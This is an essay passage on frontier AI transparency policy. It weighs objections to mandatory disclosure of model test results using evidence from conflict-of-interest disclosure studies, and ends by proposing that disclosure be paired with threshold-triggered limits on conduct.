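A company that must publish its test results may decide not to test. METR acknowledged this risk in a June 2025 proposal, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, and suggested that companies could share some findings privately. This would reduce the embarrassment of a bad result, but companies might still avoid testing because a government that learns of a danger may demand expensive safeguards. A better answer is to require companies to run the tests as well as disclose the results, as the European code largely does.

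Critics also worry that disclosure rewards developers for writing impressive documents. Some evidence for this comes from prostate cancer, which doctors can often treat with either surgery or radiation. Sah and colleagues studied more than 250 recorded consultations and found that 71% of patients chose surgery when their surgeon admitted a bias towards it, compared with 26% when the surgeon didn't. In a randomised experiment with actors, the gap was smaller, at 74% and 65%, and the admission worked by making the surgeon seem more expert. A long and candid chapter on limitations could similarly make an AI developer look more trustworthy than its evidence deserves. Transparency scores that give a point for any disclosure add to the problem. Graders could reduce it by checking whether the conclusions follow from the results, as METR does when it reviews Anthropic's reports.

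Disclosure can be useful without many readers. Few people will read a 200-page system card, and in one study only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor's industry payments on a public website. But one specialist who finds a flaw can tell journalists, customers and regulators, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's safety framework with its system card. A one-page summary would serve everyone else, as long as the full details stay public.

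The fourth objection is about fairness. A company whose detailed reports attract the most criticism, as Anthropic's do, may decide to publish less. The dot-estimation experiments suggest a remedy. In a third version, advisers could choose whether to disclose, but the people they advised learned if an adviser had not disclosed. Because silence now looked suspicious, 23% of advisers took the payment that created a conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 39% when it was impossible. A standard form that showed which questions a developer had left blank would have a similar effect, and customers could refuse to buy until the developer answered them. Some companies joined the 2024 Index because their customers had asked about transparency.

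The most serious objection is that disclosure can take the place of stronger measures, because it is easy for a company to do and lets everyone feel that they have dealt with the problem. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against using it as a substitute for removing conflicts of interest, and Graham et al. (2025) call for more research on other policies. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors became far more accurate after the researchers changed who chose and paid them, a change that disclosure alone would not have made.

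Limits on conduct also depend on disclosure, because a regulator can't enforce a threshold without knowing the test results. But this justifies disclosure to the regulator more than a law that only requires publication. Legislators could combine disclosure with limits on conduct by automatically requiring an outside test, stronger safeguards or a delay when a score exceeds a published threshold.
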